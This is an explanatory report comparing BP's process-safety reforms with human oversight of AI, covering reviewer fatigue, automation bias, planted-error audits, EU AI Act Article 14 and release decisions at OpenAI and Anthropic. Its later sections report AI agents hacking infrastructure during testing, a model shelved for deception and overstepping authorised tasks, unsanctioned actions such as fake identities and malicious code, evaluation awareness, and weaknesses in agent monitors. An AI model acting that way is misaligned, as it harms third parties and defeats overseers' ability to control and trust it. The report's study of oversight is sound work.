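Hopkins particularly emphasises BP's decentralised structure. Engineers who answer to a business unit depend on a manager who is judged on cost and output. He recommends that they report through a separate engineering line that reaches the top of the company.

Shortly before the blowout, BP stopped having the Macondo engineers report to the operations manager, yet their team leader still gave way to that manager in the argument about centralisers. The engineering and operations reporting lines met within BP's Gulf of Mexico business, so the engineers were not independent in Hopkins's sense. Still, the episode suggests that a new reporting line achieves little unless engineers can refuse a departure from requirements and expect the refusal to stand. The Navy's submarine programme gives its technical authority that power.

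### Contractors and regulators

BP designed the well, while Transocean's crew did most of the work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that both companies had policies for reducing risk, but neither took effective responsibility for applying them at Macondo. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that BP's investigation later recommended hazard reviews of the rigs it contracted as well as those it owned. Confusion over which company was responsible helps explain why reforms did not reach the rig, but not why they stalled at Texas City, which BP ran itself.

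Weak regulation is also only a partial explanation. The offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had a conflict of interest because it also collected government revenue from oil leases, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) discusses. The government broke up the agency after the blowout. OSHA had no such conflict and found hundreds of violations at Texas City, but only after BP had had four years to correct them.

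The three main accounts overlap a good deal but emphasise different failures:

| Account | What it emphasises | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| National Commission | Poor management at BP and its contractors, and weaknesses across the industry | An independent safety regulator and an industry body modelled on INPO, the nuclear industry's peer-review organisation |
| Hopkins | Decentralised engineering, and rewards tied to the wrong measures | A strong central engineering function and indicators suited to drilling |
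| Chemical Safety Board | Unclear roles for BP and Transocean, and gaps between planned and actual work | Clearer responsibilities, better indicators and a more capable regulator |

The Chemical Safety Board used company documents that became available from 2013 and testimony from a 2016 trial, which the commission could not have seen. It was also more sympathetic to the crew. ISHN reported that, in the board's view, they did what made sense to them at the time.

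None of the explanations is sufficient alone. The late arrival of OMS best explains the missing safeguards at Macondo, while bonuses and reporting lines help explain why nobody hurried to add them.

### BP's central safety function

In September 2010 BP announced a central Safety and Operational Risk organisation. BP told Congress a year later that the organisation set requirements and provided a check on safety-critical decisions "independent of the business line". Its head reported to the chief executive, and its staff could intervene in operations. It came much closer to independent technical authority than anything the Baker Panel had recommended, and partly restored what BP had dismantled after the Amoco merger. For the last quarter of 2010, BP made safety the sole basis for bonuses in its operating businesses.

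Outside scrutiny also expanded in 2012, when BP agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges over the blowout and to accept a process-safety monitor and an ethics monitor for four years. BP's board also added directors with process-safety expertise and used an independent expert on refineries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) accepted these measures as an alternative to a recommendation it had made nine years earlier in response to Texas City.

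BP has not had another blowout on the scale of Macondo, but such accidents are so rare that this is weak evidence that the new organisation works. BP's description of the organisation's powers does not show how often its staff refused a plan.

### The Toledo refinery fire

On 20 September 2022, a fire killed two brothers working as operators at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, which BP ran and half owned. During a disruption, naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, filled a drum designed for gas. The two men drained some of it onto the ground, and the vapour caught fire. Control-room staff had received more than 3,700 alarms in the previous 12 hours, or about five a minute.

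At both Texas City and Toledo, liquid overfilled equipment and BP relied heavily on people to notice and respond. In 2004, Texas City's managers told a senior executive that they would rely on "people-dependent" controls where possible instead of buying new hardware. A working automatic shut-off could have stopped the flow at either refinery without anyone having to pick out the right alarm.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigators cited Texas City in their report on Toledo, according to the board's *Investigation Digest* (2025). By the time of that digest, the board had closed 25 of its 26 Texas City recommendations. But the board can close a recommendation even when it finds the response unacceptable, and closure does not mean anyone has since checked whether a change is still in place.

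### How long do reforms last?

BP's history does not show how long safety reforms usually last, because researchers study BP for its disasters, and a company whose reforms lasted would attract less investigation. ExxonMobil is a common counterexample. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, it imposed one management system across the company, and in 2006 it abandoned an expensive well in the Gulf of Mexico because of the danger. But ExxonMobil is also only one company, and nobody knows how either company would have performed without its reforms.

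A company can have a disaster even after a successful reform. If a company has 30 hazardous sites, each with a 1 in 200 chance of a fatal process-safety accident in any year, the chance of at least one such accident within five years is about 53%. Halving the risk at every site would still leave a chance of about 31%. Deepwater Horizon is stronger evidence against BP's reforms than this calculation suggests, because investigators identified particular safeguards that BP had adopted on paper but not applied at the well.

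The case also suggests that organisational changes may weaken safety reforms more than the passage of time does. Amoco's process-safety group disappeared after a merger, and the task-completion rate at Texas City fell soon after managers changed the bonus formula. A company could therefore recheck its safety reforms whenever it merges, replaces a chief executive or rewrites its bonus scheme, as well as at fixed intervals.

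## What could keep human review of AI output meaningful?

Reviewers of AI output do best when they have enough time and spend it on the cases most likely to be wrong. The strongest evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where radiologists found more cancers when AI helped decide which X-rays needed a second reader. Researchers have tested most other remedies only in short experiments, if at all. In software development, people approve so many AI requests that they often miss dangerous ones.

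### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

Coding agents are AI programs that write software and can run commands on a user's computer, and many ask permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents.

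Anthropic used a planted error to find out what people miss. It hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support making the checker the default in place of manual approval. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they probably cared less than someone protecting their own files. But low stakes don't explain why the testers did worse later in a session, because the stakes were the same throughout. Fatigue or habit is a likelier reason, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start.

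Surveys suggest that ordinary users have similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reading the code afterwards does not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than the others, so awareness of the danger does not seem to be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

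### What changes with experience

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer line-specific comments in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall.

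Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does, because reviewers who merely trusted the AI more would have kept inspecting its work just as closely. But people mostly comment when they find something wrong, so better code would also attract fewer comments. Nobody measured whether the code improved.

New users of Claude Code let it run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of steps compared with 5%. They may have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. The figures do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

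*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 36 people completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. In 79% of the cases where they missed a fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation therefore cannot use reviewers' stated confidence to find out whether they are missing faults.

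### Automation bias and lost skill in medicine

Doctors are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced only about 46%.

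*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The AI may also have prevented other errors, so this figure does not show that it made them less accurate overall. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) argues that the danger of automation bias is greatest when a task is demanding, time is short and the system seems authoritative. Pathologists examining bone marrow often face all three conditions, and hospitals adopt AI for this work partly because specialists are short of time.

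Using AI may also weaken the skills that doctors need to check it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

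This was a before-and-after comparison, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the decline. If the AI caused the decline, that is worrying for oversight, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided is also less likely to notice one the AI has missed.

### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer needs to understand the job, follow what the agent is doing and stay alert. When the agent does most of the work, the overseer gets less practice at the job and loses track of the details. Repeated approvals also tire the overseer. As a result, the overseer is least prepared when something unusual goes wrong, which is when a human is most needed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial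 automation in 1983.

Mitchell and colleagues add that users' fatigue could affect the AI itself. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems, so if tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward agents for producing work that is easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues have not measured this effect.

The evidence supports parts of their argument. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so skill at the underlying job seems to matter. But people who often used AI agents were no worse at finding faults than people who rarely did, though with only 36 participants the study could have missed a moderate effect. The doctors in the Polish study used AI as an assistant, so it is unclear how far that result applies to people who only supervise.

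One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow and authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. Adapting will be harder for these reasons, but only studies lasting years could show whether people manage it.

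### When there are too many changes to read

Suppose a company's AI agents propose 400 code changes a day, and each takes 15 minutes to review carefully. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours. Three reviewers working eight hours each have 24 hours, which leaves 3.6 minutes per change. The company could hire ten more reviewers or let the team review only some of the changes.

To compare the options using invented rates, suppose that eight of the 400 changes contain a serious fault, and that a 15-minute review catches 80% of faults while a 3.6-minute review catches 30%.

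| What the reviewers do | Faults caught on average, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Three people read all 400 changes for 3.6 minutes each | 2.4 |
| Three people read a random 96 changes for 15 minutes each | 1.5 |
| Three people read the 96 riskiest changes for 15 minutes each, and these contain six of the faults | 4.8 |
| Thirteen people read all 400 changes for 15 minutes each | 6.4 |

Reading fewer changes properly is better than skimming them all only if the company can tell which ones are risky. With these numbers, careful reading finds more only if the 96 chosen changes contain more than three of the eight faults.

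Without guidance, reviewers may try to check everything even when checking selectively would work better. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make.

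### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the AI's advice cannot simply adopt it. This resembles an independent double-check of a medicine.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to reduce over-reliance on AI. They asked 199 people to suggest healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that wants satisfied users may avoid them.

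In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not make the task longer. But because it also reduced agreement with correct advice, it suits cases where the AI is often wrong, or where a disagreement sends the case to another person.

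It also suits a diagnosis better than a long piece of code, because a programmer who worked out the whole answer first would be doing the agent's job. It would take less work to write down, before looking at the code, two or three tests it must pass. This might have exposed some of the hidden faults in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, but no one appears to have tested the approach.

### Forced reasons and better displays

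An organisation can also require reviewers to explain each approval. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking what evidence would change the reviewer's mind, and Gitau wants doctors to confirm an AI's recommendation explicitly before it enters a patient's record. Confirmation can easily become a formality. A written reason takes more effort, but a reviewer can paste the same sentence every time or ask an AI to write one.

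Asking reviewers for reasons may work better if someone later judges their decisions. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that people in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. An organisation could therefore ask reviewers to give reasons for a few high-risk decisions and have a colleague discuss some of them with the reviewer.

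Better review interfaces have had disappointing results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Faster checking helps a team with 3.6 minutes per change, but the added confidence could make people stop looking too early.

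Displays can still make the work more bearable. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, spent three months with eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's chats with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see whether their feedback made any difference. A filter for choosing conversations and a way to share examples with colleagues both helped, but the tutors still doubted that their comments mattered. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once, a problem that a new display could not fix.

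### Planted errors and second reviews

Reviewers of AI output may become more careful after seeing how they did on planted errors. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51% in the next three. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

The extra alertness may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an occasional planted error would do little to keep people alert, especially since people tend to miss rare faults.

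The imaginary team would have time for frequent tests. Adding eight faulty changes a day to the 400 would add about 29 minutes of reading, at 3.6 minutes each. After 20 working days, the company would have 160 results, enough for a fair estimate of the team's catch rate. Each reviewer would have seen only about 53, too few to rank individuals reliably.

Planted errors cover only faults somebody thought of, so it helps to have a second person re-examine a random sample of real approvals. In Gujarat, auditors apparently reported more accurately once engineers were rechecking their readings. Rechecking 20% of approvals, as the engineers did there, would take this team up to 20 hours a day. A 2% sample would take two hours a day and produce 160 rechecks in 20 working days. If 5% of approved changes were faulty, those rechecks should include about eight faulty changes, and the second reviewer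 would catch most of them. The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's comments.

Yu and colleagues suggest auditing long runs of approvals by the same person. That could be a useful addition, but a long run is weak evidence of carelessness, because a reviewer who rightly approves 90% of changes has a 12% chance of approving any given 20 in a row.

### Rotating and observing reviewers

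Yu and colleagues recommend rotation, as do Mitchell and colleagues. The measured effect of familiarity among factory auditors was small, and nobody appears to have tested rotation for reviewers of AI output. Anthropic's testers became less careful within a single session, which suggests breaks during the day could matter more than a new reviewer every few months.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that people regularly do the underlying job without AI. After the Polish study, this seems sensible for colonoscopy, although no trial has shown how much unaided practice preserves a doctor's skill. Doctors would miss some adenomas in those sessions that AI would have helped them find, so the hospital would have to weigh that harm against better oversight later.

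An organisation can also observe its reviewers, as airlines observe crews on routine flights. Software could record whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether reviewers stop asking questions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could turn the measures into targets.

Counting activity could also mislead. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who fixed a hidden fault spent about 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Software that treated time without typing as idleness would have underrated some of the best reviewers. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably indicate good review either. A colleague who sits with the reviewer and promises not to report names might learn more, but this too is untested for AI review. *Human oversight of agentic systems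 in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or based on artificial tasks.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish trial tested a complete reorganisation of review and measured what happened to patients. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI software first scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

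Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, without causing more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. The cancer news service ecancer reported that interim results had shown 44% fewer readings.

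Radiologists still read every mammogram rather than just approving finished AI diagnoses. The time saved on low-risk images far exceeded the time spent on second readings of high-risk ones. The radiologists saw the AI's assessment before deciding, so hiding its advice is not always necessary. The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the scores, the marks or the new division of work.

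The trial leaves open whether some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. It was also not designed to show whether radiologists would lose skill over ten years of reading with AI. The hospitals could find out which cancers they had missed, because many of the women with missed cancers developed symptoms before the next screening, but a company that approves a subtly wrong legal summary may never learn of the error.

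A software company could copy the method by having a separate system score each change for risk, because a system that scores its own code may miss the same faults twice.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
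- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally also requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. That comes close to an independent double-check.

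These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Bauer, an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit, education and the courts. For AI covered by Annex I, which deals with products already subject to EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028.

Bauer points out that Article 14 requires a reviewer who can in fact overturn the output, not just one who is present. But a regulator can more easily check whether a company has appointed and trained a reviewer than whether that reviewer would notice a mistake. Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision and no required rate of catching errors, so a company could probably produce good paperwork for a reviewer who has 15 seconds per case. Results from tests with planted errors would be better evidence that the reviewer can catch mistakes.

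### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies algorithms and public policy, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. Green examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect, but that the policies still reassure the public. This lets agencies adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. Green proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the overseers can do their job. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead.

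Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires effective oversight and lists automation bias as a danger, so a powerless reviewer would not satisfy it. This answers Green's objection only if regulators test what reviewers can do. Defenders can also point out that a person refused a loan or a job still benefits from having someone who can reverse the decision, even if that reviewer catches only some of the errors. This benefit does not justify using a system that would be unacceptable without the reviewer.

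The Swedish trial suggests that Green's demand for evidence is realistic, at least where mistakes eventually become visible. It also shows that human review of AI can work well, which is a reason not to abandon it. Green's criticism applies most strongly to institutions that have a person review AI output but never measure what that person catches.

### Volume, speed and models that change

Remedies from older industries assume that people can examine a reasonable share of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than 0.01% of the activity of internal AI agents at leading AI developers reaches human safety reviewers. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human attention, reading them at that pace would take almost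 two years, though the company would presumably assign more reviewers.

At this scale, people mostly review what AI monitors select for them, so they also need to check a random sample of what the monitors passed. Pistillo and colleagues recommend planting faults throughout the agents' work and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They report that outside testers have tested the monitors this way, but that nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers.

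An agent can also do a great deal before anyone stops it. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another 2.5 hours. Careful review afterwards suits work that can wait, such as an unreleased code change. Before an action that is hard to undo, the agent has to wait for the reviewer, which brings back the pressure to approve quickly.

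AI models also change more often than refineries or aircraft do. Reviewers learn which mistakes a model tends to make, and some of that knowledge goes out of date when a new version is released. For example, Anthropic's comparison of its product with OpenAI's came with a warning that OpenAI had released a new version the previous week, which could change the results.

A yearly revalidation would therefore be too slow. A company could instead treat each new model as a change to a hazardous process and go back to fuller review until it has fresh evidence. If reviewers examined 300 randomly chosen changes from the new model and correctly found no serious fault, they could rule out a serious fault rate above about 1% at 95% confidence. This would take the team of three a little over three days at 96 careful reviews a day. If the reviewers caught only 80% of serious faults, the same result would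 rule out only rates above about 1.25%, so the company would also need to estimate what share of the new model's faults its reviewers catch.

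## Do AI developers have reviewers who can stop a release?

The leading AI developers all have internal reviewers, and OpenAI dropped a planned model in September 2026 after it did badly in safety tests. But the people with the final say mostly work for, or help govern, the company that would profit from the release. Outside evaluators can publish their disagreements but cannot block a release, and none of the US state laws passed so far appears to give anyone that power.

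### Who decides inside the companies

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group reviews tests of a new model and advises whether its safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. Above them is the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that this committee could halt a release even if the release was within the company's own risk thresholds. The foundation's and company's boards had almost all the same members at the time, but the committee's chair did not sit on the company's board.

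Anthropic's chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" decide together whether to release a model, under the 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Before going ahead, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose most of the board. Google DeepMind's framework requires an internal governance body to approve the safety case for a model that reaches certain dangerous capabilities. An earlier version named three internal councils that might give this approval.

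| Body | Who appoints it | Can it refuse a release? | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leaders | No, it only recommends | The chief executive or a delegate |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Yes | Presumably the full board |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | Anthropic | Decides jointly with the chief executive | The board, in principle |
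| Google DeepMind's governance bodies | Google | Yes, by rejecting the safety case | Not publicly clear |

All four can presumably see any company data they ask for. The companies pay most of these reviewers, and none of the frameworks appears to require a company to announce that it overruled a reviewer's objection. NASA did better on this point in 2006, when the public knew that two senior officials had voted against launching STS-121.

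Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is also one of its founders, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that outside evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A founder almost certainly holds equity and so would not meet that standard. Anthropic did not write the standard for its own staff, but the reason for it applies to them too.

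These frameworks also keep changing, and a company that can rewrite a requirement does not need to ask anyone for a waiver. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Stopping work before release

A veto over releases can come too late, because a model can do damage while the company is still testing it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached internal systems during testing and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.

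For its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model does what people intend. A failing result could block even internal use. This forcing function applies at an early stage, where the false tests of Navy steel suggest that checks are needed. It will work only as long as nobody lowers the pass mark to meet a deadline.

Companies can reach different decisions in similar circumstances. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had reported similar behaviour in its own tests.

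A high risk rating does not necessarily prevent a release either. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed it for more testing, then launched it on 3 September, reserving its strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). OpenAI itself judged whether it had the safeguards required for that rating.

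### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that these were serious faults in a model that OpenAI expected to be much better at working without human help.

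The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can lead to a refusal, but it is much weaker evidence of independence. Press accounts don't make clear who made the final decision, or whether anyone senior wanted to release the model. An independent reviewer matters most when the person in charge wants to go ahead, so if the chief executive, the safety chief and the product teams all agreed, the decision didn't test anyone's authority.

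Refusing was also easier than it might have been. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so customers already had a powerful new model, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. NASA was in a similar position when it sent Starliner home empty, because another spacecraft was available for the crew. A model that deceives its users is also a worse product, so OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to refuse. Refusing would be harder if customers loved a model but it failed a test of some rare, catastrophic risk, especially if a competitor had just released something better.

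### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent more than eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to prepare safeguards for each one. The work took about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a person-year, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

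This was unusually deep access, but Anthropic controlled its limits. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

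METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the work, although it accepted free use of the company's models. It is also well funded, with commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to its *Updates*. Anthropic therefore can't punish criticism by withholding a fee, as a polluting plant in Gujarat could under the old system. But it can withhold access, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Companies can also hire their evaluators. METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

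Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, since faster progress elsewhere could be dangerous, but readers cannot check whether each redaction was necessary or whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly.

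METR could at least reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR had worse terms for an earlier, smaller review published in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed that review entirely, though it made no redactions. Letting a second outside body, such as a government institute, read the full version would be one way to check the evaluator while protecting secrets. Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supporting a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company.

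### How METR disagreed with Anthropic's risk report

According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

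The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement. In November, METR also estimated about 2, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, and a company close to its own threshold has an incentive to say it is below it. Shuttle managers had a similar incentive when they decided whether a foam strike counted as an anomaly.

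METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

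METR's criticism may have hastened that announcement, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Either way, the public learned of the disagreement, which would not normally happen with an internal reviewer. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. Returning auditors can become more lenient, but METR does not seem to have done so.

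METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR staff have also spent three weeks at Anthropic and three at OpenAI trying to defeat the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents, and found weaknesses at both. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

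### Government testers

The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute does not rely on AI companies for money. It tests some models before release, but companies give it access voluntarily and it cannot stop a release.

The institute's results can still be uncomfortable for developers. During cybersecurity tests, it documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), published when both models were already on the market, the institute reported that they had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off. It said this supported OpenAI's "critical" rating.

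AI models, like pilots on check flights, may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. When a model suspects a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use, and giving the institute a veto over releases would not solve this problem.

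### What state laws require

Three US states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), and The Paypers covers the other duties in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| State | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
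| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
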